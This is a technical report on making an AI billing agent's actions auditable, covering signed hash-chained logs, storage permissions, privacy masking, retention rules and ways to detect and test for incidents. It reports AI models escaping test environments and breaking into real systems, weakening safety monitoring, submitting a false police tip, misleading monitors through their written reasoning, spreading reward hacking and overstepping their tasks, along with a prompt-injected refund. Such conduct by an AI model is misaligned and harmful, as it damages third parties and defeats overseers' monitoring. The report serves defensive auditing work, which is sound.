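The audit log shows that the console issued the refund from the agent's account. The gateway log links the refund to clerk 417, but only as the person who started the task. It contains no approval from the clerk for this refund, because the policy did not require one.

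The browser recording shows the email on the screen about a minute before the click. The email may have prompted the refund, but the agent might have issued it anyway after seeing two equal payments. The transcript is stronger evidence that the email was the cause, because it shows that the model received the patient's sentence and then gave it as the reason for the refund.

A model's written reasoning can be an incomplete or inaccurate account of what influenced it. The hospital can test the explanation by connecting the same model to a copy of the console that cannot send money and giving it the same captures several times, with and without the patient's sentence. If the model issues the refund only when the sentence is present, the email caused the refund. The test requires a full transcript rather than a summary, including the exact screenshots and text the model received, the model's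 version and its instructions.

If the model issues the refund only when the email is present, the hospital has a reason to add the radiology check to its policy. If the model issues the refund even without the email, the model's instructions need a better definition of a duplicate payment. Neither result would show whether the patient lied or forgot the second scan.

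## Keeping recordings intact, attributable and confidential

The hospital's explanation of the $180 refund depends on a sentence in the agent transcript. If someone could have edited that transcript in the three weeks before the investigation, that sentence is weak evidence. For example, a clerk might have told the agent to treat the two payments as duplicates and later deleted the instruction to make the patient's email look like the cause.

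To serve as evidence, a recording has to be complete, unaltered, dated and tied to an identity. Cryptography is good at detecting changes and establishing dates, but completeness and identity depend more on where the hospital puts the recorder and who controls it.

### Linking each event to the one before

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes from data of any length, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different result. A recorder can use it to chain events together. If *e_i* is the *i*th event, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then

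*h_i* = *H*(*h_(i−1)* ‖ *e_i*).

Suppose a session has 5,000 events and the refund click is event 4,212. Altering the click changes its hash and all 788 hashes after it. An investigator who recalculates the chain will find that the final hash no longer matches the stored one.

An intruder who can write to the log can also recalculate the hash chain. Replacing the last 789 hashes takes a fraction of a second, and the new chain is consistent. The chain therefore reveals the tampering only if someone else already has a copy of a hash from before the change.

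Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source audit trail for agents that the vendor runs but cannot edit, because the customer can verify the hash chain. This protection covers only entries the customer has already anchored by saving a later hash. A customer who first looks at the log after a dispute has no saved hash to compare it with.

### Signed checkpoints and short proofs

At regular intervals, a separate program called a signer can sign a checkpoint containing the number of events so far and a hash that covers them all, then send a copy to another machine. To hide changes to the log, an intruder would also need the signer's private key and control of the other copy.

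The event count reveals deletions at the end of the log, which a hash chain alone would miss. An intruder could still remove events recorded since the last checkpoint without contradicting any checkpoint. With a checkpoint every minute and an agent that acts every five seconds, that could be about 12 actions. The gateway could prevent this for refunds by holding each request until a signed checkpoint covers it.

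The hospital may later have to prove to a card company, for example, that one event was in the log. With a simple chain, the card company would need every event from the refund to the next checkpoint, including other patients' data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing events in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, the root, covers every event.

With eight events, the proof for event 3 works like this:

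1. The card company hashes event 3.
2. It combines the result with the hash of event 4, which the hospital supplies.
3. It combines that result with the hash covering events 1 and 2.
4. It combines that with the hash covering events 5 to 8, and compares the answer with the signed root.

The hospital supplied three hashes for a log of eight events. A log of *n* events needs log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so a million events need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new events added only at the end.

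A hash can still give away a short or predictable event. If event 4 contains only a date of birth, the card company could hash every possible date until one matches. The recorder should add a long random value to each event before hashing it, and disclose that value only with the event.

Tracekit, the recording system that Tracekit Box uses for its signed decisions, combines both structures. Ghosh describes a hash chain for each run inside a Merkle tree. Outside witnesses can also sign the tree's checkpoints, which makes it harder for an operator to show auditors different versions of the log. Ghosh's demonstration run holds 102 signed records, which anyone can verify offline.

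### Fixing the date

A checkpoint signed by the hospital shows the time on the hospital's own clock, which an administrator can change. A time-stamping authority provides an independent date. Under the Time-Stamp Protocol, an internet standard from 2001, the recorder sends the authority only the checkpoint's hash, so the authority never sees the patient data. The authority returns a signed statement containing the hash and the time.

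The statement proves that the checkpoint existed by that time, but the events in it could be much older. The recorder can limit how old they could be by writing each statement into the log before adding more events. If a statement from 10:01 comes before the refund click in the chain, and a statement from 10:02 covers the click, the recorder added the click between those times. This dates the log entry rather than the click itself, so a recorder that held events back would still give misleading times.

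In the disputed refund, one-minute limits are too wide to show whether the click came before the console's entry, so that order has to be established from the refund number. But the limits would stop someone from inventing a clerk's approval three weeks later and inserting it into the original session.

### Tying the session to an agent and a clerk

A valid signature identifies only a key. To connect that key to the people and software involved, the recorder needs to start each session with an entry that contains the session and delegation identifiers, the agent software's hash, the model version and the instructions given to the model. The identifiers should come from the identity service and the hosting system, not from the model.

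Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends capturing much of this in the harness, the software around the model, because it assembles everything the model reads and receives each tool call before execution. The transcript should not be kept there, however, because an intruder who takes over the harness could change old entries. The harness should send each entry to the separate recorder immediately, so that a later takeover can falsify only new ones.

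### What an intact log leaves unproved

Signing an event does not check whether it is true. If a hostile page takes over the browser and sends the recorder fake page changes, the log will contain them with correct hashes, dates and signatures. Ghosh describes the same limit in Tracekit Box, where verification proves that a record is intact but not that the job was correct or harmless.

The recorder can also miss events. An action that never reaches Tracekit's signer leaves no record. Box does not separately record programs a command starts inside the virtual machine, but it records their activity when that activity crosses the machine's boundary, for example by opening a network connection.

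Some losses are visible in Box's log. If Box cannot record a command's result, it counts the missing result in a gap record. When it refuses more than 20 connections per second, it stops recording each refusal and adds a summary count instead. Other recorders could also make losses visible by numbering every event, writing a regular "still running" entry during quiet periods, and adding a closing entry when the session ends. If the closing entry is missing, the session either crashed or lost the end of its recording.

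Independent records are better evidence that a recording is complete. The billing console's log should list one refund for each refund request the gateway allowed. If the console lists a refund that the gateway never recorded, either the agent had another route to the console or someone removed the gateway's entry. Tamper-evident storage makes the second explanation much less likely.

### Keeping the recorder out of the agent's reach

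An agent can damage its own record without malicious intent. It might delete log files to free disk space, or turn off a recorder that is slowing the browser. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases where its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave related advice that month. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A log folder that the agent can write to is one of the simplest misconfigurations it could find.

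The recorder should therefore run outside the machines that host the browser and the agent's software. Those machines can send it events but should not be able to stop it, change its settings or access stored events. Running the recorder as a separate program on the same host may not isolate it enough. Ghosh gives Tracekit only a development-level assurance rating when the signer shares a user account with other software, because another process under that account could access the key. Stronger assurance requires running the signer under its own account and having a witness on another host.

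Staff duties need the same separation. A billing supervisor who can approve refunds should not administer the recordings, and the engineer who maintains the agent should not control the signing key. The hospital's compliance office could hold the checkpoints. One checkpoint per minute for a year is about 526,000 records, which at perhaps 200 bytes each would take up roughly 105 megabytes.

If the recorder stops working, the gateway should hold refund requests, just as it should when the policy engine fails.

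### Who can write, read and delete

AWS publishes sample permissions for the role that saves AgentCore Browser's recordings in the customer's S3 storage bucket. They allow the role to upload, read and list files across the whole bucket, but not to delete any.

That protects the recordings less than it seems to, because uploading a file to S3 under an existing name replaces the old file unless the bucket's owner has turned on versioning. An intruder with this role could erase part of a session by uploading an empty file named `batch_2.ndjson.gz`. The role can also read every earlier recording in the bucket, so one stolen credential could expose thousands of patients' data.

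Two S3 features address the overwriting problem. Versioning keeps the old file when someone uploads a replacement, and Object Lock blocks deletion of a stored version until a set date. In Object Lock's governance mode, administrators with a special permission can remove the lock early. In compliance mode, not even the account's most privileged user can, although closing the AWS account would still destroy the files. Keeping a second copy in an account under different administrators protects against that.

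The table compares AWS's sample with a safer arrangement for the hospital.

| Who | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording role in AWS's sample | Yes, including over old files | Every recording | No |
| Typical account administrator | Yes | Every recording | Yes, unless a lock prevents it |
| Safer recording role | New files only | No | No |
| Investigator | No | Assigned cases only | No |
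| Records administrator | No | No | Only after the retention date |

AWS's recording page does not mention versioning or Object Lock, so the hospital has to set them up itself. It should also test whether recording still works without the role's read permission. If the service needs that permission, the hospital can limit the exposure by moving finished recordings to another bucket every few minutes.

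### Custody during an investigation

Once an investigation begins, people copy, open and analyse the recording, and mistakes or tampering can happen at each step. NIST's main guidance here, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent et al., 2006), predates AI agents. It recommends a chain of custody, which is a log of everyone who held the evidence, what they did with it and when. Investigators should store the original securely, work only on a copy, and use hashes to check that both are unchanged.

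The guide was written with seized computers and disks in mind, but the same steps work for a cloud recording:

1. A records administrator places a hold on the recording, the gateway log, the console's audit log and the transcript, so that none of them expires during the investigation.
2. An investigator downloads a copy of each, checks its hashes against the signed checkpoints and writes down the result.
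3. The storage service logs every later access. AWS does not log reads of individual S3 files by default, so the hospital has to turn this on in advance.
4. The investigator replays the copy offline and notes the player's version, because a different version might rebuild the page differently.
5. The report identifies the exact events behind each conclusion, so that someone else can check them.

Hashes can also save time in court. Since December 2017, the US Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes. The other side can still argue that the original was wrong.

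The October 2026 document by NIST, NSA and CISA covers evidence in guidance written specifically for agents. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that it followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

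Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", belongs to the response stage, along with practice 6 on stopping unwanted activity. These two aims can conflict for a disposable browser, because shutting down the machine stops the agent but also erases the browser's memory, which may contain the only trace of an exploit. The hosting service could instead cut the machine's network connection, save its memory and then shut it down.

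The document's definitions also show why an investigator needs the page content as well as the agent's actions. An "SI control incident" (SI, or super intelligence, again means AI) is one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that break its operator's rules, such as an unauthorised financial transaction. Actions that result from a prompt injection count as instructed, so a refund caused by an injection would not primarily be a control incident. Two identical refunds can therefore fall into different categories depending on whether the agent had read a planted instruction, which an investigator could not determine from a log of requests alone.

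NIST is planning more detailed advice. Its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists evidence collection and an update to NIST's incident response guidelines as future work, based on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

The hospital can test whether its evidence is usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to design their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack comes. A simple drill would be to pick an old refund at random and have an investigator find its records, verify the signatures, decrypt the recording and explain what happened.

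### Passwords and patient data in the recording

Controls that preserve a recording also preserve any secrets in it. This problem was already serious when companies recorded website visitors to study how people used their pages. In 2017, Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan of Princeton University found session replay scripts on 482 of the 50,000 most visited websites. The scripts sent typed text and page contents to outside companies, often without visitors' knowledge.

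Masking failed in ways that are still relevant. The replay services excluded password fields, but some mobile login forms used an ordinary text field so that people could see what they typed, and the recordings captured those passwords. The pharmacy Walgreens had marked many fields on its website for removal, but a replay company still received the names of medical conditions and prescriptions alongside users' names. Some services also showed recordings of encrypted pages over unencrypted connections, which exposed the pages' contents during replay.

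An agent's recording can contain more than those scripts collected. A clerk's password that is masked in the DOM recording may still appear in the CDP log as key presses and in the network log as part of the login request. The network log may also contain the session cookie. AWS's recording page doesn't mention masking for either log.

The hospital can check this by logging in to a test account with an invented password, such as a random 20-character string, and searching every recorded layer for it. It should repeat the test with a false card number and patient name, and after every major update to the billing console. It also needs to search for encoded versions of these values, since web forms often replace some characters with codes.

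### Masking at capture and what it costs

Masking is safest at capture, before the recorder stores or sends the data. A password removed later remains in backups and locked copies, and removing it changes the hash of the event that contained it. But investigators cannot recover data that the recorder never saved, so the choice of what to mask affects what they can establish.

| Data | Treatment at capture | Cost to the investigator |
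|---|---|---|
| Passwords, one-time codes and cookies | Remove completely | Very little, if the log still shows that a login occurred |
| Card numbers | Keep the last four digits and a keyed fingerprint | Must use the billing system to identify the card |
| Patient's name and address | Replace with the account number | Cannot tell if the page showed the wrong patient's name |
| Refund amount | Keep | None |
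| Patient's email | Keep, with tight access limits | None, but the privacy risk remains |

A keyed fingerprint is a hash calculated with a secret key. The same card always gives the same fingerprint, so an investigator can see that a refund went to a different card from the payment without seeing either card number. An ordinary hash would not protect a 16-digit card number from a thief who knows the first six and last four digits. The other six digits have a million possible combinations, and the card's built-in check digit reduces these to 100,000, which a laptop could try in well under a second.

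The email text has to stay in the recording because a planted instruction could be anywhere in it. If the recorder masked all free text, the hospital would know that the agent issued a refund after reading a message, but not that the message contained the instruction to do so. Hidden text elsewhere on a page has to stay for the same reason. A filter that removes card numbers from free text is reasonable, since patients sometimes put them in emails, but it will miss card numbers in some unusual formats.

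### Encryption and restricted replay

S3 encrypts stored files by default but decrypts them automatically for anyone with permission to read them, so this encryption protects against a stolen disk but not an overly broad role. For stronger protection, the recorder can encrypt each session with a separate key before upload. It then encrypts that key with a public key whose private half only the investigation team can use, and erases the unencrypted session key when the session ends. Someone who takes over the recorder can read the current session but none of the earlier ones.

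If the recorder hashes events after encrypting them, an outside witness can verify the log without being able to read it. The compliance office can then keep the checkpoints and verify the whole archive every night, while only the investigators can read the patient data.

Viewing a recording should require a case number and a second person's approval, and each viewing should create a log entry. AWS offers a standalone viewer that opens any past recording in a bucket if the user supplies its session identifier, so the bucket's permissions determine who can watch. Engineers who only need to know why a button failed can work from the console errors and a masked replay. Videos that investigators export for a meeting need the same protection as the original recordings, because they are just as readable and easier to forward.

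### Legal duties and retention

Record-keeping rules require some logs to be kept for a minimum period, while privacy law favours deletion. Three sets of rules are most relevant to an agent like this one.

| Rules | Records covered | Minimum period | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health law) | Required policies and documentation, including written records of required activities | Six years | In force |
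| PCI DSS 4.0.1 (payment card industry standard) | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | All requirements in force since 31 March 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs from high-risk AI systems | Six months | Originally from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems |

HIPAA also requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. Many organisations keep raw logs for six years to be safe, although HIPAA does not explicitly set that period for every log. An outside company that stores recordings containing patient data will normally need a HIPAA contract with the hospital.

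PCI DSS, a contractual standard rather than a law, requires organisations to protect audit logs from alteration, copy them promptly to a central server or another place where they are difficult to change, and detect changes to existing entries. It also forbids keeping a card's security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form. A recorder that captures this code from a payment form can therefore put the hospital in breach, however well it protects the file.

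The EU dates are less settled because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists individually. A European hospital should therefore check the amended text. An agent that helps decide whether someone qualifies for publicly funded healthcare is probably a high-risk system, while a refund agent probably is not. Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, applies in either case and requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need.

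Suppliers' copies may disappear much sooner than these rules allow. Darinor notes that OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement. The hospital therefore needs its own copy of the transcript from the first day.

It would be sensible to keep different records for different periods. Gateway decisions and audit logs are small and contain little patient data, so the hospital could keep them for six years. Full recordings and transcripts are much more revealing, so it could keep them for only six months. That would cover the 120 days that card networks commonly allow for disputes, and a hold could preserve the few needed longer for an investigation.

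The Object Lock date should match the planned deletion date, because a compliance-mode lock set to six years by mistake would force the hospital to keep patients' emails for six years. When the period ends, the hospital deletes the recording, its encryption key and any random values used in its hashes. The hashes can stay in the log so the hospital can still check the remaining entries.

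## Finding incidents in recorded sessions

A recording lets someone reconstruct an incident, but a person or program first has to notice that something went wrong. The hospital learned about the mistaken $180 refund only because the radiology department pointed out the second scan. Otherwise, the complete, signed recording would have stayed in storage until its deletion date.

In 2026, AI companies searched large stores of logs and found that their models had broken into other organisations' systems weeks or months earlier. The logs were transcripts of tests and training runs, not recordings of isolated business browsers, and the models involved ran without their usual safeguards, so the number of incidents can't be used to estimate how often a refund agent would go wrong. But a hospital reviewing its recorded sessions would also have to find a few bad ones among a great many ordinary ones.

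### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden text. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test machines connected.

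Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the second day of the review. In six runs, about one in 23,500, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had kept the transcripts but had not noticed the intrusions before the review, and neither had the two organisations it could reach.

The search also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, staff found more runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems. The first search did not cover that batch, so a more accurate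 detector would not have found this fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of agents working under other agents. It did this in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
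2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

Even the flagged transcripts would take one person about 380 working years to read, at five minutes each. The first stage limits what the search can find, because the transcripts it discards never reach the second. If each stage catches 95% of the incidents it examines, the two together catch about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

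### A false tip on a police website

An agent can also cause harm without breaking into anything, by submitting a public form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The form was a police tip line, and both the police and Anthropic confirmed to ABC News that the tip, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, was false (*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

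According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. On 18 July the model wrote to the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

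Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the tip. A search for break-ins could easily miss this kind of session, because the agent used the form in the normal way and only the content was false. It could also miss the session with the refund for the second scan, where every click looks ordinary. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

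### The Medicare portal

In OpenAI's case, a long delay followed the discovery as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs.
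- **10 September:** OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Agency staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms the vulnerability.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. It later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company acknowledged it should have notified the government sooner.

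### Late detection and late notice

The delay before a company finds an incident is separate from the delay before it tells the people affected.

| Incident | When it happened | Delay in detecting | Delay in telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | Three to four months for the earliest | 3 days for the two organisations it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | About seven months | Less than six weeks |
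| False police tip | 18 July | 72 days | 11 days at most |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 54 days at most | At least 29 days |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly all of that delay came before Anthropic knew, whereas at least a third of the delay in the Medicare case came after OpenAI knew. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes two further incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months later.

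Late detection is harder to prevent than late notice because it takes a search that works, while timely notice mainly takes a decision to notify and the right contact. The hospital should know in advance whom to call at the card processor and the billing console's vendor rather than rely on a public inbox.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about them, so a company that never searches could have nothing to report. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is stricter about patient data. A hospital must notify patients no more than 60 days after it knew of a breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. A hospital with months of unread recordings might struggle to show that it had been diligent.

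### What a random sample can find

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, before the July incidents, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is likely to miss rare faults, although it works well for common ones.

Suppose the billing office runs 200 refund sessions a day on 250 working days, which makes 50,000 a year, and five of them are bad. Reviewers examine a random 1%, or 500 sessions. The chance that these include at least one of the five is

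1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. To raise it to 95%, the reviewers would have to examine about 45% of all sessions. They could also open a bad session and fail to recognise it. In a replay of the $180 refund, they would see two equal payments and a plausible email.

If all 500 sessions look fine, the office still can't rule out a serious problem. The 95% upper limit on the rate of bad sessions would be about 3/500, or 0.6%, or 300 bad sessions a year. Random review is useful for measuring common errors, though, and it can find incidents of a kind nobody thought to look for.

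### Automated review and false alarms

A program can check every session. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad sessions (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one session in 10,000 is bad, then 100,000 sessions contain 10 bad ones and 99,990 good ones. The detector produces

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true finds and

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

About 99% of its alarms are therefore false, but it can still be worth using. The billing office would get roughly 505 alarms a year, or two per working day, and these would include an average of 4.75 of the five bad sessions. A random sample of 500 sessions would take about as much reading but include an average of only 0.05 bad sessions, so the office would see 95 times as many by reading the alarms.

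A second automated check can shorten the list further. In this table, the second check is assumed to have the same error rates as the first and to make its mistakes independently.

| Sessions remaining | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 49,995 |
| After the first check | 4.75 | 500 |
| After the second check | 4.5 | 5 |

Assuming that the two checks are independent is optimistic if they use similar models, since an email that misleads one may mislead the other. It would be better to start with fixed rules on structured records, such as matching the console's refunds to the gateway's log. A rule that compared refunds for duplicate payments with the radiology department's bookings would have caught the $180 mistake without anyone opening the recording.

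A model could then read the email, payments and transcript in each flagged session and answer a narrow question, such as whether the payment record supports the refund. Because the reviewing model reads the same hostile text as the agent, it should not be able to access the billing console, delete records or close a case.

The people who handle the alarms can also dismiss real ones by mistake. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A clerk who has seen hundreds of false alarms may expect the next one to be false too. The hospital could require a written reason for every dismissal and have a second person recheck some of them.

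### Choosing which sessions to read

Staff can also choose sessions for full review because they seem risky, even if no alarm went off. For the refund agent, these might include sessions with refunds just under $500, sessions in which the gateway denied a request, and the first sessions after a model update.

Suppose 2,000 of the year's 50,000 sessions fall into such groups and contain four of the five bad ones. If staff review a random 500 of those 2,000, the chance of including at least one bad session is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. If they instead review a random 500 of all 50,000, the chance is about 5%.

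These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on choosing the right groups. Anthropic's first search also targeted runs that might have had internet access, but it missed the January incident because its list was incomplete. The hospital should still review some sessions at random and revise the groups after each incident.

### Live alerts

A later review cannot stop a refund that has already gone through. Since July, Anthropic has used a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

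A false alarm is more disruptive during a live check than in a later review because it interrupts legitimate work. Two interruptions a day would be acceptable in the billing office, but checking every click instead of only refunds would cause enough of them to be a nuisance. A later review can also use evidence that isn't available during a live check, such as a patient's complaint or a second scan in the radiology records. The hospital could check refund requests live and review whole sessions overnight.

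Anthropic also tested the automated checker from its coding agent on the first three incidents. The checker would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one, 55% in another and only 7% in the third, which looked unusually like a normal exercise. Each attack run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a checker had many chances to catch it. A bad refund may take a single request, as the police tip did, so a checker that misses half of harmful requests would let about half of those refunds through.

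### Why reviewers need the transcript

A monitor can work from the agent's actions alone or also read the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitor on the first three incidents, it would probably have missed one of the incidents it flagged if the model had not written in its reasoning about the harm it had caused. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to see from the rest of the transcript.

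Written reasoning can mislead a monitor too. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the model's mistaken account of its situation led the monitor to classify the activity as harmless. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic's staff had also relied too heavily on the models' explanations. In September, the company said its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong.

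The hospital should therefore keep the transcript alongside the browser and network records, and review suspicious sessions with and without the model's reasoning. If it kept only the gateway log and the screen recording, its reviewers would see only the agent's actions.

The hospital also has to search before the records expire. Anthropic found the January incident about seven months later, when a hospital that deletes transcripts after six months would have had nothing to search. Browser Run keeps recordings for at most 30 days, so a recording of the police tip would have been deleted six weeks before Anthropic found that incident. With an automated review each night, the hospital would have months to investigate further, and it can place a hold on any session that still needs an explanation.

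## Testing the three controls together

A nightly review could find the mistaken $180 refund for the second scan, but only after isolation and the gateway had both let it through. A hospital has to test the three controls as one system to learn how often that would happen.

### Five threats against three controls

In this table, a control "prevents" a threat if it stops the harm when it works as designed, "limits" it if it stops only part of the harm, and "reveals" it if it leaves evidence of the threat. The agent that exceeds its task has two rows because the gateway can block only what its policy forbids.

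| Threat | Isolation | Access checks | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page exploits the browser | Limits: a disposable machine confines most attacks | Limits: the hijacked browser can send only requests that the policy allows | Reveals: logs kept outside the machine survive, though the browser's own may be false |
| Content redirects the agent | Limits: egress rules restrict where data can go, but the text gets through | Limits: blocks a new card, but not a false claim that fits the rules | Reveals: keeps the planted text and the model's response |
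| The agent exceeds its task with a forbidden request | Does nothing: the console is a permitted site | Prevents: the gateway denies the request | Reveals: logs the denied attempt |
| The agent makes a permitted but wrong request | Does nothing: the console is a permitted site | Does nothing: the agent, account, card and amount all pass | Reveals: but only if someone looks |
| A thief uses stolen credentials | Limits: deleting the machine removes its copies of the login, but doesn't revoke them | Prevents: rejects requests from other machines, if there is no way around the gateway | Reveals: shows a request with no matching session |
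| Someone alters the records | Does nothing: the records are elsewhere | Limits: few people can write to the store | Reveals: saved checkpoints no longer match the log |

The three controls together are weakest against a request that is permitted but wrong. The hospital knows which agent sent it and for which clerk, but the payment still goes out.

Agents often do more than their users asked. Rashidi cites a study that found harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses them. A tight policy would block some of these actions, so 17.1% is not an estimate for this row. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.6% as unauthorised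 access. Nobody verified the reports, and people post about what annoys them, but they seem to complain much more often about agents overdoing a task than about unauthorised access.

### Why separate scores mislead

Suppose isolation fails to contain 10% of attacks, the gateway allows 10% and reviewers miss 10%. If these failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

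Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three controls for one shared reason, while the remaining failures are independent. Each control still misses 10% in its own test. If *m* is the share that each control misses and *c* is the shared part, the share that gets past all three is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × ((*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*))³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501.

That is about 5%, or 50 times as many successful attacks. The separate scores are identical in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from them which case it is in. Improving one control may not help much. Even if the gateway made no independent mistakes, 5% of attacks would still succeed.

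If one administrator login can edit the allowlist, raise the refund limit and delete recordings, whoever steals it can disable all three controls. Using a single vendor for the browser, gateway and recorder creates a similar risk, because one flaw in its sign-in system could expose all three. A trusted proxy may decrypt the traffic, hold the real session cookie and produce the network log. An intruder who controls that proxy could send a refund and leave it out of the network log, and the billing console's audit log might then be the only independent evidence.

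Controls can also fail together because they lack the same information. In the $180 case, neither the policy engine nor a reviewer would have information about the second scan. The radiology check would help, but separating the administrators or vendors would not.

Testers should assume that an attacker has taken over each shared component in turn, and record which of the three controls still work. For example, they could use the administrator's login to try to send a refund to a new card and then remove every trace of it.

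Bad behaviour can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could see each other's work and could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. If refund agents share notes, one agent's bad shortcut, such as treating any two equal payments as duplicates, could spread in a similar way. A test of one agent working alone would miss this. The simplest precaution is not to let the agents share notes.

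### A test plan for the refund agent

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems attack an organisation's controls before it deploys them. They advise using AI attackers only where actions outside the test's scope cannot harm critical systems. The hospital therefore needs to run these tests on a copy of the billing console, with invented patients and a card processor that moves no money.

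1. **Copy the real set-up.** The test should use the same model version, browser image, policy, recorder and staff procedures as the live service.
2. **Write the cases.** These should include ordinary refunds, requests the agent should decline, and attacks for every row of the threat table. Permitted but wrong refunds need their own group so that an average does not hide them.
3. **Run every case with all the controls on.** Models vary from run to run, so each case needs several attempts.
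4. **Turn off one control at a time.** This shows what each control adds. Testers should also replace the agent with a script that sends hostile requests directly, as the CELLMATE researchers did, so that the result doesn't depend on the model refusing.
5. **Score the outcome in the console and the card processor.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, often saw agents carry out a harmful action and refuse it afterwards. A transcript that ends in a refusal is therefore poor evidence that no money moved.

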